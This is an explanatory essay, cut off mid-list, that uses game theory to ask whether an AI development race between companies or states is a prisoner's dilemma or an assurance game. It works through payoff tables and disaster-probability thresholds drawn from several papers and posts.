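# Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game: telling which one an AI race is, and changing it

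## The two games and the question that separates them

In an AI race, companies or states build advanced AI faster than they would without rivals. They may race even when all of them would prefer that everyone went slower. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two standard explanations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each rival gains by racing whatever the others do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each rival would rather go slowly along with the others, and races only because it doubts that they will. Both games can end with everyone racing, so seeing that outcome isn't enough to tell which game the rivals are in.

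Developers' statements of intent do not show which game they are in either. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each announce that they would slow down if the other did. A may be in an assurance game and mean that it would choose to slow once it learned that B had. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma can make the same announcement in good faith, meaning that it would accept an arrangement under which both slow, because that beats both racing, while knowing that it would pull ahead if its rival slowed first and nothing bound it to do the same. It can also make the announcement in bad faith, since a developer that intends to race usually does better if its rival holds back.

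### Solving the two games

Each developer, or player, can either hold back or race. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including profit, prestige, safety and the welfare of other people. A player's payoff is T if it races alone, R if both players hold back, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone. A choice is dominant if it is better for a player whatever the rival does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own.

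*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a payoff table for each game. The prisoner's dilemma table below adds 3 to each of Clifton's payoffs so that both games use the same four numbers. This doesn't change how the payoffs compare with one another. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
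|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and by symmetry for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each developer then gets 1, although each would get 2 if both held back.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
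|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the payoffs 3 and 2 have swapped places, and the others are unchanged. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better to race, getting 1 instead of 0. Neither choice is dominant, because A's best choice depends on what B does. Joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria, because a player that alone abandons restraint falls from 3 to 2, and one that alone stops racing falls from 1 to 0. Both players prefer joint restraint, but they can still end up racing. A player that considers only the worst case will race, because racing guarantees at least 1 and holding back could bring 0. A less cautious player will hold back if it is confident enough that B will too, and the larger P−S is relative to R−T, the more confident it must be.

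Clifton calls the two motives for racing "greed" and "fear". Greed is T−R, the gain from racing against a rival that holds back, and fear is P−S, the loss a player avoids by racing against a rival that races. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both equal 1. In the assurance game, fear is still 1, but greed is −1. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the same distinction for states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The prisoner's dilemma, he wrote, contains "offensive as well as defensive incentives" to defect, meaning to race, while the stag hunt has only the defensive ones.

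### Deadlock and harmony

Changing one payoff in each table gives two more games, and an analyst has to rule out both before treating a race as a failure to cooperate.

If P, the payoff when both players race, rises from 1 to 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, the game becomes deadlock. Racing is still dominant, but both players now prefer the joint race to joint restraint, so no agreement could give both a better outcome. A developer in this position that calls for a joint slowdown does not want one. An article on disarmament in E-International Relations applies the model to states that value mutual arming, typically because they want to keep their status as strong military powers.

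Now take the assurance game and raise S from 0 to 1.5. Holding back was already the better choice against a rival that holds back, and it has become the better choice against a rival that races. It is dominant, and the game is harmony. A developer in harmony needs neither a treaty nor any confidence in its rival. (The same change to the prisoner's dilemma gives a different game, chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other.)

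| Game | T | R | P | S | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Preferred joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race | Both hold back |
| Assurance game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back | Race | Both hold back |
| Deadlock | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Harmony | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

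The labels depend only on the order of the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. The assurance game requires R > T, P > S and R > P. This leaves open how T compares with P, and writers differ on it. In the story in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2003), a hunter who goes after hare gets the same whatever the others do, so T equals P. Skyrms also counts as a stag hunt the case in which a hare hunter gets slightly more when the others hunt stag, because there is less competition for the hares. A player's best reply to its rival is the same in both versions.

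### Where the games came from

The hunting story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1754), which imagines early humans hunting deer together. Each man understood that he had to stay at his post, but if a hare passed within reach, he went after it and cared little that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau attributed this to shortsightedness, since these men gave no thought even to the next day. His hunter leaves while the others are still at their posts, which looks more like greed than fear. Jervis made the story an assurance game by stipulating that each man prefers stag to rabbit, so mistrust, rather than shortsightedness, has to explain why a hunter leaves. A hunter may worry that a companion has misunderstood the situation, cannot control his impulses, or doubts a third member of the party. If he voices the worry, he makes the others more likely to leave, which gives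 him more reason to leave first.

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in early 1950, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with the dilemma's payoffs a hundred times. Flood described the work in a 1952 report for the RAND Corporation. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry traces RAND's interest in game theory to its possible uses in global nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In one common version, two suspects each get one year in prison if neither confesses and five years if both do, but if only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. In an AI race, racing corresponds to confessing.

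The economist Amartya Sen (1967) distinguished an "isolation paradox" from an "assurance problem" in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper on how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates both for any number of players. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, although everyone would prefer universal cooperation. In the assurance problem, cooperating is best if all the others cooperate, and defecting is better otherwise.

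Jervis applied both games to arms competition and added a problem that the hunters do not face. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which he called the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy threatened any country with a coast or colonies, whatever the British intended. This mechanism is compatible with either game. It explains why states that all want only safety can go on fearing that the others want to dominate them.

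### Asking about T and R

Would a player still hold back if it were sure that its rivals were holding back and nobody could punish it for racing?

If a player knew that everyone else would hold back and that racing would go unpunished, it would hold back in an assurance game and race in a prisoner's dilemma. The question therefore compares R, the payoff when everyone holds back, with T, the payoff from racing while the others hold back. Hammond's formal treatment shows why this is the right comparison, because with many players the isolation paradox and the assurance problem differ only in whether cooperating or defecting gives the higher payoff when everybody else cooperates. The question excludes punishment because a fine, a lost contract or the prospect of retaliation in a later round can make restraint worthwhile for someone who would otherwise race. If a developer holds back for fear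 of a regulator, that shows the regulator is effective, but not that the developer would keep to a slower pace without one.

A British army memorandum from 1903, which Jervis reproduces, shows how easily planners overlook this comparison. W. G. Nicholson was considering whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, given the chance that Russia would build one. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded in favour of building. In the terms used here, he had established that P exceeds S, which is fear. He never considered the case in which neither side built, an omission that Jervis thought strongly biased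 the analysis. Nicholson's assessment implies that Britain would have preferred that case to both sides building, since it would have been just as secure without the expense, so this was not deadlock. But the memorandum doesn't establish whether the defensive advantage was worth the money, and so whether Britain would have built a railway if it were certain that Russia would not. The situation could therefore have been either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

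Scholars can make the same mistake. Clifton reports that arms races are among the most prominent applications of the prisoner's dilemma, and explains that neither side wants to disarm while the other builds up. But that fear applies equally in an assurance game. To establish a prisoner's dilemma, one would also have to show that each side would build up even if it knew its rival was disarming. Jervis described white Rhodesians in the 1970s as caught in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, while assuming that all of them were willing to stay in the country if most of the others stayed. On the definitions above, that is an assurance game. The remedy he discussed also suits an assurance game. Guaranteeing fair payment for the property of those who left would reduce the loss from being among the last to leave and so, paradoxically, make people more likely to stay.

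### Two kinds of agreement

The games also differ in whether an agreement needs enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, both developers would sign a binding deal, because each would get 2 instead of 1. Both may also sign the same deal without enforcement, but each then gains by breaking it, whether or not it expects the other to keep it. In an assurance game, they would sign the binding deal and would also keep the unenforced one, provided each believes the other will. In *Institutions and Common Property Externalities*, a study of shared grazing land, Runge (1981) draws this contrast from Sen's two games. Runge argues that a promise between the two prisoners is unstable unless an outside authority enforces it, whereas in the assurance game keeping a cooperative agreement "is its own reward." Runge allows that outside authority may still be needed where assurance is incomplete.

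A prisoner's dilemma therefore calls for enforcement, while an assurance game calls for mutual confidence. Suppose inspectors could prove to A that B had stopped a dangerous training run. In an assurance game, the proof may be enough to make A stop too, because A wanted to stop as long as B did. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would learn from the same proof that it can race unopposed. Inspection helps there only if breaches that inspectors find are punished heavily enough to bring T below R. Jervis says that expecting the other side to cooperate makes cooperation more likely in both games, but he has repeated play in mind. In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice however confident A is that B will hold back.

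Overgrazing, Runge's own subject, illustrates how a wrong diagnosis can lead to bad policy. Economists often treated it as a prisoner's dilemma among herders, and many planners concluded that only private property, imposed and policed by the state, could stop it. Runge cites a survey of pastoral land in six African countries, from Senegal to Chad, which found that the many attempts to impose individual rights had met with "abject failure". Elsewhere, land once held in common had passed to influential people, including high-ranking officials. Runge (1981), in *Common Property Externalities*, argues that the herders faced an assurance problem, which rules devised by the group itself could solve. The failures are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because a badly designed rule can fail in either game. Runge also attributes the difference between the games to whether herders take account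 of what others are likely to do, but the difference lies in the payoffs. A herder in a prisoner's dilemma can predict his neighbours perfectly and still gain by adding another cow.

A developer can also make the opposite mistake, treating a prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game. It may then slow down first to show good faith, but its rival will keep racing, and the developer that slowed will get the worst payoff in the table.

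## Working out the game from the prize and the danger

The two games differ in whether a player gains more from racing alone (the payoff T) or from joint restraint (R). Nobody can observe these payoffs, but both follow from a player's beliefs about what it would gain by building the most advanced AI systems first, how likely those systems are to cause a disaster, and how bad that disaster would be. In the simplest models, two equal rivals each choose once, without knowing the other's choice.

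The rivals' behavior is a poor guide to these numbers, because people can compete hard for a prize they would be better off without. Developers say they are racing and are plainly going fast, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly".

### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas, derives the game from a few payoffs and one probability. Each player can build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or hold back. If neither builds it, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one player builds it first and keeps it under control, that player gets a positive payoff W, and its rival, now at the winner's mercy, gets a negative payoff L. If the winner loses control of its AI, which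 happens with probability q, both get a negative payoff D. Ikaxas assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

A player that races alone is certain to finish first, and one that holds back alone is certain to lose. In a joint race each has an even chance. The payoffs are therefore:

- T = (1−q)W + qD
- R = 0
- P = (1−q)(W+L)/2 + qD
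- S = (1−q)L + qD

Holding back is the better reply to a rival that holds back when T is below 0. Writing |D| for the size of the disaster without its minus sign, that happens when

q > W / (W + |D|).

Ikaxas also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, because the winner takes all its gains from the loser. L is then −W, and P reduces to qD. That is below 0 whenever disaster is possible, so both players prefer joint restraint to a joint race. P−S is (1−q)W, which is positive unless disaster is certain, so racing is always the better reply to a rival that races. Only the order of T and R can change, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it.

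Suppose disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, with W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9. The threshold is then 1/(1+9), or 10%.

| q | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Assurance game |

The threshold falls to 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and is 50% if disaster is only equally bad. Ikaxas was answering Hunter Ash, who had written that mutual restraint could not work unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%", since a country that held back while its rival secretly built a controllable AI would lose. L, the payoff for losing that worried Ash, does not appear in the threshold. A player that races alone cannot lose, because its rival builds nothing, so making L worse does not change T or R. It only raises P−S, and therefore how confident a player must be that its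 rival will hold back before it does the same. Making L milder can have a larger effect. If L is −0.5 in the example, a joint race is worth more than joint restraint whenever q is below about 2.7%, and the players are in deadlock.

To apply the threshold, an analyst needs q and the ratio of |D| to W. Estimates of q are easy to find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The paper uses 10% because those answers allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate, and the chance would presumably be higher if they didn't. Ikaxas notes that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have both given figures of 10% or more.

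The ratio is harder to estimate. If q is 10%, the game is an assurance game only if disaster is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good. If q is 5%, disaster has to be more than 19 times as bad. Ikaxas considers a ratio of 9 conservative, because disaster would mean the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. That is a good reason to adopt such a ratio, but it is weaker evidence that the people making the decisions have adopted it. An executive's stated probability of disaster also doesn't show how much that executive values winning.

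### When AI arrives whether or not anyone races

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to substitute for people in most or all economically and militarily important thinking, is certain to arrive. Two countries each choose whether to hold back, developing AGI at a baseline pace, or to race, developing it faster and giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive, because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one races, the other still gets AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c because of the added danger.

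- T = (1−x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1−x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5−x)(A−B) − c. The product (0.5−x)(A−B) is the expected gain from racing against a rival that holds back, because racing raises the chance of being first by 0.5−x, and first place is worth A−B more than second. If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and the order of the payoffs makes it an assurance game. P−S equals the product alone, because a country whose rival is already racing bears the cost c whether or not it races too.

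If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Multiplying that increase of 0.2 by the gap of 8 between A and B gives 1.6.

| c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | Assurance game |

Despite their report's title, Abraham and colleagues do not estimate A, B, x or c, so they leave open which game the United States and China are in. They do say that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. But by their own formula, the game can be an assurance game even when the benefits of being first are larger than the risks. In the second row, being first is worth 8 more than being second and the danger lowers the payoff by only 2, yet the game is an assurance game because racing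 secures only a fifth of the gap. A reduction equal to half the gap is always enough to make it an assurance game.

The harm from losing also works differently here. Suppose a country thinks coming second would be a calamity worth −10 instead of 2. (Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but the formula doesn't require it.) The gap is now 20, the gain from racing is 4, and a cost of 2 no longer prevents a prisoner's dilemma. The country has more reason to race even against a rival that holds back, because that rival is still building AGI and may finish first. In Ikaxas's model a restrained rival builds nothing, so fear of losing doesn't raise T. The same two countries, without changing their beliefs, could therefore be in an assurance game over a proposal to stop and in a prisoner's dilemma over a proposal to slow down.

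### Whether the prize brings the danger with it

In both models, an analyst can combine a huge prize with a small danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this combination is inconsistent, because the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look worthwhile also make it extremely dangerous. They grant two assumptions to people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The second is defensive realism, the view that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

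Given those assumptions, a state that saw its rival close to superintelligence would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent. It would have reason to attack the project first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leading state might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leading state would have no one to race. It might hide the project, which they think unlikely given the data centres, energy and researchers involved. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

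A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built, because an AI that can overwhelm a great power's armed forces can also overwhelm its owner. Katzke and Futerman argue that for one state to pull so far ahead, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers little time to develop methods of control. Even if the state kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a democracy might win the race and then fall to a coup.

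This argument rightly addresses T, the payoff from racing alone. Showing that a joint race is dangerous would lower only P, the payoff when both sides race. But a state racing alone would also face an alarmed rival, a system that had improved too quickly to control, and a concentration of power at home. Only the pressure to cut safety work to keep up with a competitor would ease.

The argument doesn't include a comparison of the sizes of the prize and the danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a danger that grows with the prize need not outgrow it. The rest of the argument depends largely on defensive realism. A state that wants only security gains little from superintelligence if its rival has none, so its W is close to 0 and even a small q puts it in an assurance game. A state that wants dominance has a larger W. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's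 proposal that democracies "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" to explain why China and Russia would feel threatened. The proposal also suggests that some people who favour racing want more than security.

The assumptions do not guarantee restraint either. In one of their examples, American leaders believe that they have a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. If they regard Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, they will build it out of fear. They would hold back if they put the chance of China building it below 10%.

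The payoff table printed in *The Manhattan Trap* contradicts its text. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the table gives a player 10 if both hold back, 2 if it holds back alone, 0 if it races alone and 1 if both race. These payoffs describe harmony, in which each player does better to hold back whatever the other does. According to the text, however, if one player races, the other does better to race too. Swapping the 2 and the 0 makes the table match the text, so the payoffs in the two cells where only one player races were probably printed in the wrong order. The difference matters to anyone who uses the table, because Katzke and Futerman recommend that states verify each other's restraint, and states in harmony would not need to.

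### Whether being first is decisive

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning the race would bring dominance. A very advanced AI might let its owner dominate countries with today's systems, but not a rival whose AI was only slightly behind. Dominance would then require a large lead, and there are several reasons to expect small ones. Pushing the frontier forward may be harder than catching up, particularly if a laggard can train a model on the leader's outputs. States can also steal models, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A state that is falling behind can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

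AI that improves itself might open a large lead anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result, in which case no country would have won. They accept that none of this is conclusive, since AI may also strengthen AI companies' defences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports warnings that advanced AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, but also the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

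A smaller prize lowers the threshold. If W falls by half in the example from the LessWrong post while D stays at −9, the game becomes an assurance game at a q of about 5.3% instead of 10%. A player may also doubt that it would win any prize even if it raced alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives an example in which winning is worth at most 1.5 and the chance of disaster is at least 10%. A player would then need odds of about 3 to 1 on winning for it to make sense to break an agreement. Those odds fit a scale on which keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both losing and disaster are worth 0, since 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1. A player certain to win would get 1.35 by racing, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. On these numbers, the agreement holds because a player that breaks it might lose the race, since a 10% chance of disaster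 would not be enough to deter it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing a payoff table step by step. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. They first lower P to 1 to reflect the dangers of racing. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone still yields 4, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. They then lower T to 3, level with R, because of their doubts about a decisive advantage. A player still loses nothing by racing, which is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. The game becomes an assurance game only at the last step, when they raise R to 5, mainly to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

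They intend the numbers to show only the order of the payoffs. But the order depends on that last step, and they don't say how likely states are to arrange the cooperation that justifies it. They could have made a stronger case by applying the danger to T as well as to P, since a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to, and that a country's restraint makes its rivals less likely to race.

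### What joint restraint is worth

Setting R at 0 assumes that a player is neutral about a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If R isn't 0, the threshold becomes (W−R)/(W+|D|). Suppose W = 1 and D = −9. A player might value the pause at 0.5 because it expects to benefit from safer AI later, in which case it is in an assurance game when q exceeds 5%. If it values the pause at −0.5, perhaps because patients will die of diseases that AI could have cured, it is in an assurance game only when q exceeds 15%.

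A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that winning might be better than disaster is bad, since disaster kills everyone alive but winning could mean using a large part of the universe's resources according to one's own values. If winning is three times as good as disaster is bad, the threshold is 75%, and almost nobody's estimate of q is that high. But a player with such long-term values also has little to lose by waiting. If careful development would eventually deliver 90% of the same prize, then with W = 3 and D = −1, R is 2.7, and the threshold drops to 7.5%. Long-term values favour racing only if the player expects to lose the prize by pausing, for instance to a rival whose values the player finds abhorrent.

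The game also depends on what a pause achieves. Suppose the players stop for some years and then race anyway. With L = −W, as before, the pause is worth the later chance of disaster multiplied by D. If q is 20% today, racing alone is worth −1, as in the table. If researchers can use the pause to bring the later chance down to 10%, R is −0.9 and the game is still an assurance game. If they can only bring it down to 15%, R is −1.35 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

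In the limiting case, the pause makes nobody safer. The disaster term is then the same in T and R and cancels out, so racing alone is better than pausing together, however terrible the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where a player that waits does not change the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The severity of a catastrophe there does not affect when the players deploy AGI. It does matter in a nuclear standoff, because a country that does not strike first also avoids retaliation. The more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant the country is to strike. The result for AGI depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the risk. A player who thinks that safety research needs time, and that a pause would provide it, has no reason to accept the result.

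### When the second AI adds to the danger

In the models so far, a player whose rival is racing does not make a disaster more likely by joining in. This is because Ikaxas assumes that the first superintelligence settles everything, and Abraham and colleagues use the same c whether one country races or both do.

Ikaxas noted in the comments that the game can become harmony if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Let r be the probability that it does so when the winner's AI has not. T stays the same, because only one AI exists when only one player races. But when both race, the second AI adds a second source of danger, so holding back becomes the better reply to a racing rival once r exceeds W/|D|. When disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is about 11%. If the second AI is exactly as dangerous as the first, the game is an assurance game only when q is between 10%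 and about 11%. Above that range, each player does better to hold back even if its rival races.

The RAND model behaves in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost as a limitation, and it is easy to relax in the worked example. If a second racer adds more than 1.6 to the shared cost, racing is no longer the best reply to a rival that races. The assurance game with c = 2 then becomes harmony, while the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1 becomes chicken, because each country would still race if its rival did not.

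An analyst who expects AI disasters to come from the most careless developer should therefore hesitate to assume that a race is an assurance game. If two careless developers are much more dangerous than one, a worried player has reason to stop even if the other does not.

### Whose gains and whose estimates

The game depends on the payoffs to the people making the decision, which may differ from the payoffs to everyone else. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, ranks the outcomes separately for two players and for humanity, from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best. Joint restraint gets a 4 for humanity but only a 3 for each player, because each would get a 4 by racing alone. The post calls this a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing eventually destroys the catch, and with it the reason to overfish, but nothing similar reduces the prize for AGI. But the ranking assumes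 that T exceeds R. The post concedes that if racers expect to lose control of what they build, racing alone is worth closer to 1 and the game moves towards a stag hunt. The post differs from Ikaxas's mainly over what the people in charge believe.

Private gains can make the difference large. The commenter who thought that winning might outweigh disaster also pointed out that superintelligence could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Someone who thought winning was half as good as dying in a disaster was bad would race alone at any q below 33%. Waiting solves this problem for someone with impartial long-term values, but not for an executive who may be dead or out of office by the time a pause ends. Ikaxas replied that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, but allowed that the heads of AI companies very well might.

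A government can also give disaster too little weight by measuring success narrowly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. A government that counted only growth would treat human extinction as nothing more than lost output.

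Dread of a rival can have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that losing was worse than risking nuclear war, and might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. If an official thinks disaster is no worse than losing, and that winning is as good as losing is bad, then |D| equals W and the threshold is 50%, close to the figure Ash had in mind. But an official who fears losing and has little wish to dominate has a much smaller W. That official would race if the rival was racing, and would stop if sure that the rival had stopped.

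Finally, the two players may disagree about q. Abraham and colleagues assume that they don't, and mention differing perceptions as something for later work to add. Suppose that disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and that A puts its probability at 20% and B at 5%. A has the payoffs of an assurance game and B those of a prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A, if it understands this, will race too, so the only equilibrium is a joint race, even though A would gladly have held back alongside B. Rendall and colleagues describe this danger as one in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. (Rivals can also differ in strength, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives separate thresholds for a frontrunner and a laggard.)

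B, like any player in a prisoner's dilemma, would hold back only under a binding agreement. Without one, A's trustworthiness would matter to B only if B's estimate of the danger rose above 10%.

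## How sure of the rival a player must be

In an assurance game, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, so knowing that an AI race is an assurance game isn't enough to predict what the players will do. Each player may know that the other prefers joint restraint and still race because it expects the other to race.

### The required confidence

Suppose a player thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. It expects pR + (1−p)S if it holds back and pT + (1−p)P if it races. Holding back is better when

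p(R−T) > (1−p)(P−S).

The left side is the gain from joining a restrained rival, weighted by the chance that the rival is restrained. The right side is the loss from holding back alone, weighted by the chance that the rival races. Solving for p gives the required confidence:

p* = (P−S) / ((P−S) + (R−T)).

With T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, R−T and P−S both equal 1, so p* is 50%. In a prisoner's dilemma R−T is negative, and a player does better by defecting however sure it is that the rival will cooperate.

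In Ikaxas's model, when losing is as bad as winning is good, P−S is (1−q)W and the two differences add up to q|D|. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, p* is (1−q)/(9q). The last column of the table below shows how p* changes if losing is as bad as disaster, as it was for people who would rather be dead than Red.

| Chance of disaster (q) | p* if losing is worth −1 | p* if losing is worth −9 |
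|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 40% | 17% | 50% |

The game becomes an assurance game at a 10% chance of disaster in both columns, but crossing that threshold changes very little at first. A player who puts the chance at 10.5% must still be about 95% sure that its rival will cooperate, even in the milder case. At a 20% chance, dread of losing raises the required confidence from 44% to 80%.

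The RAND model gives an even simpler formula. P−S is (0.5−x)(A−B) and R−T is c minus the same amount. The two add up to c, so

p* = (0.5−x)(A−B)/c.

In the worked example (0.5−x)(A−B) was 1.6, so a country facing a shared cost of 2 has to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Abraham and colleagues say joint restraint is as stable here as a joint race, which is right in the sense that neither country gains by switching alone. But restraint is easier to upset, because it ends once a country has a little more than 20% doubt about its rival, while a race ends only if a country becomes 80% sure that its rival will hold back.

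The chance that the rival is not in an assurance game also limits how sure a player can be that the rival will hold back. Suppose A puts the danger at 12% and thinks there is a 25% chance that B puts it below 10%, in which case B will race whatever A does. A can then be at most 75% sure that B will hold back, but it needs to be 81% sure to hold back itself. If A put the danger at 20%, it would need to be only 44% sure, so it could hold back despite the same doubt about B. Even then, A has to consider whether B is confident enough about A, which depends on what B thinks A believes.

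### Risk dominance

In a 1988 book, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to say which equilibrium rational players would choose based on the payoffs alone. They compared equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. Joint restraint is payoff-dominant in every assurance game because both players prefer it. Risk dominance takes into account each player's doubt about what the rival will do. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant choice is the one that is better when the rival is equally likely to make either choice, so holding back is risk-dominant when p* is below one half.

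In the LessWrong example, holding back is risk-dominant, meaning it is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what its rival will do, only when the chance of disaster is above about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, the players are in an assurance game, but racing is the safer choice for such a player. If losing is as bad as disaster, this range runs from 10% to 40%. In the RAND example, the harm from the danger has to reach 3.2 before holding back is risk-dominant, twice the level that makes the game an assurance game.

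Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, which would select restraint in every assurance game. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) doubted that the payoff-dominant outcome was always the more natural one. They asked readers to imagine a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people do best if both accept. But if declining costs nothing, each should accept only if more than 90% sure that the other will, and van Damme and Carlsson thought many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

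### How private doubt can spread

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a stronger reason to take risk dominance seriously. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possibilities, and each player observes them with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two choices, players who repeatedly rule out choices that could not be best end up making the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero.

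Their hunting example is about how many hares are in the forest, but the same reasoning applies to two developers estimating the chance of disaster. Suppose both study nearly the same evidence and each makes a small error of its own.

1. A developer whose estimate is below 10% races, whatever it expects of its rival.
2. A developer whose estimate is just above 10% thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own. It can therefore be only about 50% sure that the rival will hold back. It needs to be almost 100% sure, so it races too.
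3. A developer with a slightly higher estimate can work this out, and is in the same position with respect to the developers just below it. It also races.

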